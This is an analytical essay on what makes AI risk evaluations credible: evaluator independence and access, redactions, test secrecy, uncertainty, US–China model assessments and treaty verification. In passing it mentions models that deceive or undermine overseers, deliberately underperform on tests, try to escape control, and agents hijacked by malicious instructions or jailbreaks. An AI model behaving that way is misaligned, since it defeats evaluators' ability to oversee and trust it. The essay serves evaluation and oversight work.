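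Gyges's point about revocable access is stronger than the one about friendships, because METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic despite the friendships. But an evaluator that can lose its access has a reason to withhold some criticisms, and readers cannot see what it withheld.

Government testers don't need a company's money, but they may depend on ministers. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, describes how the White House asked the US centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. That request weakened the centre's claim to independence. An administration in a public conflict with one developer might welcome a bad result for that developer. Government testers also rely on companies for access wherever testing is voluntary, as it is in Britain and the United States.

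Independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a measurement to be credible. People can reasonably believe a company when it reports bad news about itself, and an independent tester who has seen very little of a model can't say much about whether it is safe.

### Access to the system

A tester may need no special access to show that a model is dangerous, since anyone who gets a public chatbot to write working malicious software can show others the result. But the tester can't show that a model is safe without knowing what the company did with it, which versions it trained and where it uses them.

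Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have often seen models too late. Until recently, they often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive or undermine the people overseeing them, points out that such tests could not have caught the intrusion into Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Many dangers also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model by its staff, and no test of the model alone can measure these.

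Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which state how much confidence an audit can give:

- At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak to the properties of a particular system.
- At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess the company's risks as a whole.
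- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Readers of any audit published today still have to assume that the company did not seriously deceive the auditors. The levels would make this assumption explicit.

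Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved beyond testing the finished product. In October Anthropic began giving six METR employees what it calls employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same in September, but on 16 November OpenAI announced a narrower programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

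Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff do not have access comparable to an OpenAI employee's. For six weeks from early December, they can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, some of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, and many transcripts from earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it.

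Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object most to the limits on assessors talking to OpenAI staff. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

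The restriction on conversations is serious. Evaluators can request only documents they suspect exist, and employees are the most likely source of such suspicions. An employee with a worrying story may also keep quiet if the company will know about the conversation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but thinks the programme does not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI let evaluators in voluntarily, and the pilots may lead to more. Transluce and OpenAI already plan a more complete assessment in early 2027.

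Good access alone does not make an evaluator competent. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The public also gains little if the company can stop the evaluator from reporting what it has seen.

### Who can redact, delay or veto

In September, Anthropic's Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion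 was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators.

The terms that followed differ from one evaluator to another.

| Who measures | Access and payment | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, assessing itself | Full access, at its own expense | Anthropic decides what to publish |
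| Accenture at Anthropic | Less access than METR; Anthropic pays | Narrower rights to publish than METR |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people; no payment, but free use of models | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions, and METR can disclose that it did |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff and rules on requests for more access; no payment | OpenAI can request redactions and delays; no public results on internal-only models |
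| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with limited scope | OpenAI can request redactions and delays; Apollo can explain the limits of its work publicly |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. This is an important protection against suppressed findings, but a company can still remove a lot without a veto. The first major report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published on 5 November and estimates how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk,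 along with a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

That reason is plausible, but the evidence that a new method makes research much faster, which a competitor would want, is also what the public would need to check the estimate. Redactions were less of a problem in an earlier METR exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The difference suggests that redactions depend on the question as well as on the company. Evidence about whether a model tries to escape control reveals less about how to build one than figures on research speed do.

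An evaluator's right to disclose redactions keeps them from misleading readers, although readers still can't see the evidence. If an evaluator must stay silent about what a company removed, a report that lists no problems might mean that the evaluator found none or that the company removed the findings. METR, Transluce and Apollo can all tell readers about the limits on their work. Readers of METR's November report know that they are relying heavily on METR's judgement, and they can decide how much weight to give it.

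OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a bigger gap. Transluce will be able to study such a model but not tell the public what it found. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings and can also hear its complaints about access or redactions. The committee oversees OpenAI, but the public cannot see whether it acts. A delay in publication can also keep findings from the public, though for a shorter time, and the company may have replaced the model by the time the report appears.

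A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for embedding evaluators in September, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). As long as such conditions are negotiated, each company can decide which to accept. A law could give a public body the unredacted report and let it decide disputes over redactions. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for some cases, in which the public gets a summarised or redacted version and boards, executives and sometimes regulators get the full one.

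### Publishing a test without spoiling it

Scientists normally make a measurement credible by publishing the method and data so that others can repeat it. Publishing an AI test can create a danger or make the test less useful. A good set of questions and answers about making a dangerous virus is partly a set of instructions, and even harmless questions no longer test a model properly once it has trained on them.

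Suppose a model that has never seen a 200-question test solves half of it. The testers then publish the whole test, and the next model, which is no more skilled, memorises the answers to 100 of the questions. It solves those 100 and half of the rest, so the score rises from 50% to 75%, and the public would mistake this for a large increase in capability. If the testers had published only 100 questions and the new model had memorised all of those, it would score 100% on the public half and 50% on the secret half. The gap would reveal the memorisation, and the score on the secret half would still reflect the model's actual skill.

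Testers can also publish a digital fingerprint of the secret questions before the test. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. When the testers retire the questions a few years later, they can release the harmless ones, and anyone can confirm that these are the originals. This proves only that nobody rewrote the test after seeing the results. Another competent body has to read the questions while they are still secret to judge whether they are any good.

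An institute that keeps a test's questions secret can still publish what ability the test measures, how many tasks it has, how many attempts each model gets, who grades the answers, and which score leads to which decision. These details wouldn't help an attacker much, but they might help a developer who wants to stay just below a threshold, which is a reason to keep some of the tasks secret and change them often.

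The US government has disclosed much less. It has good reasons to classify the tasks in its benchmark of hacking ability, but it has also withheld the voluntary framework under which it examines new models. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

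If officials approve a model under this framework, people can't tell whether it passed a demanding test, passed an easy one or was approved through political negotiation. The approval may reassure people who trust the administration, but it gives others almost no information. Secrecy also weakens the government's position when it restricts a model, as it did in June, because the company's critics and supporters can each interpret the order as they like.

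### A record of past accuracy

People believe weather forecasts without knowing how they are made, because they can compare the forecasts with the weather. If it rains on about 70% of the days when a weather service forecasts a 70% chance of rain, people have good reason to believe its probabilities. A strong record can therefore make up for a good deal of secrecy about methods.

AI evaluators cannot yet build a track record of predictions for the claims that matter most, because a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of how likely one is. They could build one on smaller predictions, such as when a model will pass a particular test, whether a beginner with AI will complete a laboratory task, or how many companies will report a given type of attack. They would have to publish these predictions in advance and also report the ones that turn out wrong.

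An evaluator can build a record of disagreement more quickly than a record of accuracy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low. But METR thinks it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In both this review and the May one, METR accepted the reassuring conclusion but publicly rejected part of the argument for it. The two reviews show that METR sometimes publishes things Anthropic would rather not read, which makes its agreement more informative, though they don't show that METR is accurate.

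Even a good track record may not carry over to new models or new dangers. An evaluator that accurately predicted the hacking ability of 2025's models may misjudge models that recognise a test and deliberately underperform. A track record is useful but not essential, because a new evaluator can still be credible if others repeat its work and get the same result.

### Precise numbers and false confidence

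Numbers can also make people trust a measurement too much, as those in the summary of the Reactor Safety Study did. On this view, companies and governments would do better to admit that they don't know how large the risk is than to publish estimates that look scientific.

METR's November estimate is a good test of this objection. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

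The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 assumes that METR chose the right way to analyse the data, so the true figure is less certain to lie within it than a reader might think. Across other reasonable choices, the estimate ran from 1.1, which would mean Anthropic's progress had barely sped up, to 2.9, which would mean it was making almost three years of its former progress every year. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", and it would not have been surprised by something nearer 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and called that judgement substantially uncertain.

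Reporting only "1.9 times" gives readers false confidence, and adding the confidence interval still gives them too much. Replacing the numbers with words would not solve this, because "progress has accelerated significantly" fits both 1.1 and 2.9, and readers would fill in whatever they already believed. With the full set of figures, they can see that the main doubt comes from the choice of method.

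Some officials worry that people will stop believing an institute that admits so much doubt. Experiments on other subjects suggest that the loss of trust is small. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) showed 5,780 people facts about topics such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range made people see the figure as less certain but only slightly reduced their trust in it and its source. Vague verbal warnings reduced trust more. The experiments did not cover AI or catastrophic risks, where ranges are much wider, so a government should test its own wording before relying on these results.

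The objection is strongest when a number is based on very little data. If a company asks 20 employees whether a model could do a colleague's job and none says yes, it can report "0%". Even if the 20 were a random sample, the share of all employees who would say yes could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Employees may also misjudge what the model can do, and a margin of error doesn't account for that. The company should publish the count, the exact question and the number of people who did not answer, instead of a percentage.

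## What makes a measurement credible to other states

Unlike most citizens, a foreign government employs scientists who can scrutinize another state's method and perhaps run the same test. But officials in a rival state will suspect that the figures are meant to support someone's policy, and they may gain by disputing a result that their own experts accept. For example, China's government would strengthen the American case for restricting chip sales if it agreed that a Chinese model was dangerously good at hacking, and the developer might lose customers if the government agreed that the model was far behind.

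Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that a new Chinese model is well behind the American frontier, and an American agency then reports that it is. If they believe the agency would report this 90% of the time when the model is well behind and 70% of the time when it isn't, the report raises their estimate only to 56%. If Chinese laboratories can rerun the test, the agency risks embarrassment by publishing a false result. If that risk cut the 70% to 10%, the same report would raise their estimate to 90%.

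States can make a measurement credible to one another in several ways. They can agree on a method before anyone runs the test, which stops a government from picking whichever tests favour it but does not prevent misreporting. They can run the test jointly, so that both sides' experts see the settings and the raw output, though this mainly convinces the states that took part. Or one state can repeat the other's test later, if it has the questions, the model and enough computing power. A successful repeat requires no trust in the original tester, but repeating a test is often impossible.

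### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published tests of Chinese models. Its official description on NIST's website lists among its tasks assessing "adversary" systems and working to ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards", where SI stands for super intelligence. A Chinese reader therefore has grounds to suspect the results before reading them.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely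 as the American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In the same press release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

CAISI's later tests covered newer models from DeepSeek and from two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

| Published | Chinese model | Tester | Main result |
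|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | Most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind older American models on hacking and software tasks |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | About 8 months behind the American frontier |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Similar overall to an American model six months older, and in hacking to one four months older |
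| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | CAISI and AISI | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |

The V4 result is the most instructive because DeepSeek, the model's developer, had published a different one. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) judged it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 scored 800 on CAISI's scale and Opus 4.6 scored 999. A lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so if V4 solved half of a set of tasks, Opus 4.6 would solve about three quarters.

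Most of that difference comes from three of the nine benchmarks. V4 outscored Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and came within a point of it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But V4 solved 44% of PortBench, a software test, against 60% for Opus 4.6. It also scored 46% against 63% on a test of abstract reasoning, and 32% against 46% on a hacking benchmark. PortBench and the reasoning test are not public, so a laboratory in Beijing could repeat only the public tests. It would confirm the near-ties and the hacking gap, but it could not check two of the three results that put V4 so far behind.

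CAISI took two precautions that should make its results more credible. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. Outsiders can confirm the GPQA score, but they have to take CAISI's word that it committed to the benchmarks in advance. CAISI could remove that doubt by publishing the list of benchmarks before a model comes out.

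Other researchers found a similar pattern. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight models with closed ones on 17 benchmarks, and its data and code are public. It puts the open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, or the private tests may measure skills in which open models are weaker. More private tests will not persuade someone who distrusts them, whichever explanation is right.

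AISI also tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and V4, and reported in July 2026 that they performed like closed models 4 to 7 months older. That gap was narrower than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. But Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, read CAISI's chart of overall capability as showing a gap that widens over time. Both can be right, since AISI measured hacking and CAISI averaged five fields, but a government could quote whichever trend suited it.

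### Who can repeat the results

CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on servers it controlled. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the settings and token limits, and states which benchmarks are public. Anyone with suitable hardware can therefore check the model's 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model's scores for resistance to hijacking can't be fully checked outside CAISI, because that benchmark is private.

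The American half of each comparison is much harder to check. CAISI tested the capability of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 after their developers had switched off the filters. Chinese scientists can't download these models, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer even the filtered versions in China. The scientists can therefore confirm how good the Chinese model is, but not how far it is behind the American ones.

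The comparison of safeguards has a different weakness. CAISI tested the American models with their filters on, as the public uses them, and the Chinese models without added filters, as they would run if a user hosted them. This reasonably describes what each user gets, but a Chinese expert could fairly object that it compares finished products with bare models. CAISI itself warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results.

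Some of CAISI's findings favoured the Chinese company. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, and CAISI called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. An agency that wanted only to belittle Chinese AI would have left these findings out. But they are limited evidence of good faith, because American officials who want tighter controls can also use a finding that Chinese models are strong to argue for them.

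CAISI and UK AISI assessed Kimi K3 together and published their results before its weights were public. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. By the rule of three, Kimi K3's true success rate on such tasks is probably below about 7%. It did complete a simulated attack from start to finish in one of ten attempts. The two institutes also gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, where CAISI alone had recorded 21.4% two weeks earlier. The difference is small compared with Mythos Preview's score of 57%, but a hostile reader could use it to question the results.

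British participation makes the Kimi K3 result more credible to states such as Canada or Japan. It does little to persuade Beijing, which sees the result as coming from two allies. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot has released the model's weights. The release probably did more to persuade Beijing, because Chinese laboratories can now run the public part of the test themselves.

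### The Chinese response

Chinese officials have mostly responded to American policy rather than to scores from American AI evaluations. In March 2025, after reports that US Commerce Department bureaus had banned DeepSeek from government devices, a foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to "politicizing trade and technological issues" (Zhou, 2025, *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues*).

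In 2026 the argument moved to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* translates the Chinese government's first direct reply to the charge that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 this way. The commerce ministry denied the charge and argued that developers in both countries distil models. In September, after further American announcements, the ministry accused Washington of pursuing "technological hegemony" (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The foreign ministry called a related American advisory "smears", weeks before Presidents Trump and Xi planned to discuss AI governance (The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

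The quarrel affects how Chinese readers receive any American assessment. It has no bearing on whether CAISI measured the models correctly, because a model that learned from American answers can still solve or fail a given task. The introduction to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a translation of a report by the American think tank CNAS, describes the alleged threats as lobbying material for suppressing China and presents the text as an American way of thinking rather than as objective fact.

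Chinese sources also publish a rival measure. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. A gap of 3% and a gap of eight months can both be accurate, because whoever chooses the tests largely determines the size of the gap. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, V4 averaged 96.3% and GPT-5.5 averaged 98.3%, a difference of two points. On PortBench the difference was 34 points.

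Z.ai reported no hacking scores for GLM-5.2 but reported them for GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) cites the company's figure of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which put the model ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Because a high score also advertises the model, it is weak evidence by itself. But a Chinese developer and American officials agreed that a particular ability is dangerous, although the Chinese and American governments have not reached such an agreement.

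Some of the criticism came from outside China. After the 2025 report, people claimed online that DeepSeek's weights were compromised or allowed China to spy on users. Hartford replied in *The demonization of DeepSeek* that the report contained "zero evidence" of backdoors or malicious code. This fairly corrects the online claims, but a model that is easily hijacked puts its users at risk even if nobody planted anything in it.

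In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee warned in a joint report that Chinese models can differ from others "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Hidden behaviour is technically possible. But testing cannot settle a dispute about a model if only bad results count as evidence.

### The quarrel over Soviet nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute over the size of underground explosions. In July 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither ratified it until 1990. The treaty called for them to exchange geological data and the yields of some past explosions, which would have let each side calibrate its instruments. But the exchange depended on ratification, so without this data American analysts had to estimate Soviet yields from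 seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away.

They used a formula of roughly this form, in which *m* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons:

*m* = *a* + 0.75 × log₁₀ *Y*

The constant *a* depends on the ground. Americans knew it best for Nevada, where they had conducted many tests of known yield. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is older and colder and absorbs less, so an explosion of the same size registers a higher magnitude. Seismologists now put the difference at roughly 0.3 to 0.4 units. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a site with an offset of 0.3 would overstate every yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and would estimate a legal 150-kiloton test at 377 kilotons.

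The American government corrected for geology, but experts disagreed about how much to correct. Random error also caused confusion. Even if the estimates are right on average, about half of the tests a country conducts exactly at the limit will appear to exceed it.

In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Moscow denied this and accused the United States of exceeding the limit. Many American seismologists thought the correction was too small. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and others estimated the yields from surface waves, which the deep rock affects less, and concluded that the Soviet Union was observing the limit. The CIA changed its method in 1986 and lowered its estimates, but the administration stood by its accusation. In May 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the pattern of Soviet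 tests consistent with compliance.

The two governments then agreed to jointly measure one explosion at each site. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each side brought its own equipment to the other's site. The American method used a cable in a hole close to the explosive. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and analysts could calculate the yield from the speed of the crushing without assuming anything about the mantle. Seismic stations recorded the same explosions from a distance, so analysts could compare the seismic magnitude of the Kazakhstan explosion with the yield measured at the site.

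The close-in and seismic estimates of the Soviet explosion agreed well once seismologists applied the larger correction. In June 1990 the two presidents signed a new protocol on checking compliance, and the treaty entered into force that December. One explosion per site could not prove that every earlier test had been legal, but it gave both governments a reference point that neither could dismiss as something the other had made up.

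CAISI faced a smaller version of this problem when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics. It used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. Testers who use settings suited to their own country's models may misjudge a foreign one, much as the Nevada formula gave wrong results for Kazakhstan. They can roughly check their settings by trying to reproduce the developer's own score on a public test.

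The comparison with seismic monitoring of nuclear tests fails in several other ways. An explosion has one true yield, in a unit both superpowers accepted. A model has no single true capability against which to calibrate a test, and its measured ability can rise when somebody finds a better prompt. Corrections for geology stay valid for decades, while an AI benchmark may be useless within a year. Seismic waves cross borders without anyone's permission, but a closed model gives off no comparable signal. Each superpower could record the other's explosions, whereas access to AI models is uneven, because American testers can download leading Chinese models but Chinese testers cannot download the leading American ones.

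AI tests are easier to repeat than bomb tests, which destroy the bomb. Two laboratories with the same weights can test an identical model as often as they like.

### Where states could agree on measurements

No existing forum combines expertise in testing with both the American and the Chinese governments as willing participants.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it provides on testing | Who is missing |
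|---|---|---|---|
| International network of government institutes | Nine states and the EU | Evaluations should be "transparent and, in principle, repeatable" | China, India and Russia |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Independent experts on the panel; 170 countries at the Dialogue | The panel's task is "synthesizing and analysing existing research" | Open to all member states, but the US voted against the panel's appointments |
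| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies | "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" | The US, China, Google and Meta |
| Manchester Compact, proposed by Britain | Nobody yet; Britain will seek it through the G20 | Independent checks, with disclosure of risks and incidents | To be decided; the US and China both belong to the G20 |

The network has the most practical experience, including the joint testing exercises. In February 2026, AISI published the members' agreement on how to make evaluations repeatable. If members applied it to their most important tests, a rival state would have much less reason for suspicion. But they left open how much to share about tests of dangerous abilities, which they can settle more easily with friendly governments than with China.

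The UN draws the widest attendance but has the least capacity to test anything. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first assessment in Geneva in July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Finlay and Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, led part of the Dialogue. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay 2026), they complain that scientists and diplomats still work on separate tracks, and they recommend that new systems be "independently tested against agreed thresholds of what they can do". Governments have not adopted that recommendation.

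The Paris signatories went furthest on publication, agreeing in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a public repository. This could make results much easier to compare, but the findings that matter most to a rival, on hacking and biological weapons, are the ones governments are most likely to call sensitive. Developers promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Of the network's members, only Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom had their leaders sign.

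On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced the Manchester Compact as an aim for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20 would bring American and Chinese leaders together, but it has no testing body of its own. It would have to rely on an outside one, and the obvious candidate is the network that China does not belong to.

A forum that includes China may also face American opposition. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose a side and stay out of Beijing's framework for AI. If Washington adopts such a policy, a third country that measures AI risk jointly with China could lose American cooperation.

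### Can measurement come before political agreement?

Supporters of common measurement point out that scientists can compare methods without agreeing on any limit. In 1976, government experts from East and West began designing a shared system for exchanging seismic data, twenty years before states signed the treaty that bans all nuclear test explosions. In 1986, while accusations of cheating continued, a private American group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismometers near Semipalatinsk. When political relations improved, negotiators already had methods and people they could use. These supporters argue that American and Chinese institutes should start comparing AI tests now, because they will need years of practice before any agreement can rely on the results.

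Sceptics reply that rivals cannot separate measurement from politics even at the start. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek found four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives in its models as in American ones. CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The two governments disagree about which of those statements are inaccurate, so a joint committee could not agree on the correct answers. Even the eight-month lag depends on giving mathematics and hacking equal weight. Measurement also has strategic value, since a state that learns how its rival tests for hacking ability learns something about what the rival fears and can detect.

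The history of seismic monitoring partly supports each side. The early scientific work was useful, but the joint experiment of 1988 came after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy and the two countries had signed a missile treaty. Better science alone had not ended the accusations, which continued even after the CIA's own correction.

The sceptics are right about tests of political content and about any overall ranking of national AI. Their argument is much weaker for a narrow question, such as whether a given open-weight model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Both governments have reason to want the answer, and the benchmark is already public. An American and a Chinese laboratory could each run ExploitBench on GLM-5.2 and on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, using settings agreed in advance, and then exchange transcripts. Neither would have to reveal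 a secret test or a closed model. This would show whether the two laboratories can get the same score, but it would not test the closed American models, which any serious limit would have to cover.

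## Verifying measurements and limits between states

A limit that covered closed models would require more than exchanging test results. Suppose the American and Chinese governments agreed not to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations until it had passed certain tests. Each would depend on the other's statements about work inside data centres it cannot enter. Verification means checking that such statements are true.

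Two studies, both outside advice to governments, cover the options in most detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rated dozens of methods by feasibility and by the years of work each still needed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the think tank RAND, sorted the methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself.

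### Four things a state might check

A state might want to check four kinds of statement:

- **Compute:** a training run used 8 × 10²⁵ operations.
- **Identity:** the model that the testers examined is the one the company uses.
- **Score:** the model solved 12% of a set of hacking tasks.
- **Undeclared work:** there were no other large training runs, at known sites or hidden ones.

An upper limit on the compute of a declared site is the easiest to check, because inspectors only have to count chips and don't need to see what runs on them. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, training with 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A site with 5,000 such chips can do about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, whatever its owner declares. The exact compute of a single run is harder to establish. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵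 operations may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵.

States can check a model's identity by comparing two digital fingerprints, though both sides have to trust the machine that produces them. To check a test score, a state has to confirm both the model's identity and that the test was run honestly. Undeclared work is the hardest to check, because inspectors have to establish that there is none.

A state that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. Baker and colleagues point out that a system of checks is therefore only about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden sites, the state will build a hidden site and face a 20% chance of discovery.

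The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long each method would take to prepare, counted from November 2024.

| Method | Time needed | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Under a year | Companies bought millions of chips before anyone kept a register |
| Counting chips on site | Under a year | The host must admit foreign inspectors |
| Monitoring by a secure processor beside or on the chip | 2–5 years | Each side may suspect hidden flaws in the hardware |
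| Limits on data traffic between groups of chips | Under a year | New training methods need less traffic |
| Recognising work from power use and similar signals | Under 2 years | An operator can disguise training |
| Re-running part of a declared computation | 1–5 years | Both sides must trust the computers that repeat it |
| Proof that the tested model is the one in use | 1–4 years | Current chips may not withstand a state's attack |
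| Satellite images | Under a year | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Under a year | A small, loyal staff may keep silent |

Two years later, states still have not agreed to use the methods that need no new technology, and the more technical ones are at the stage of designs and small pilots.

### Counting chips

Under a chip register, each country would list its data centres and the identification number of every AI chip in them, and update the list whenever a chip moved or changed owner. Inspectors would then look for a random sample of the listed chips. If 1% of them had disappeared, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, whether the country had 50,000 chips or five million.

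New chips are fairly easy to follow from the factory because few companies are involved in making them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips, that three firms make the fast memory they need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Existing chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, but that perhaps a million chips would remain unaccounted for, more than thirty times the number in the 29,000-chip example.

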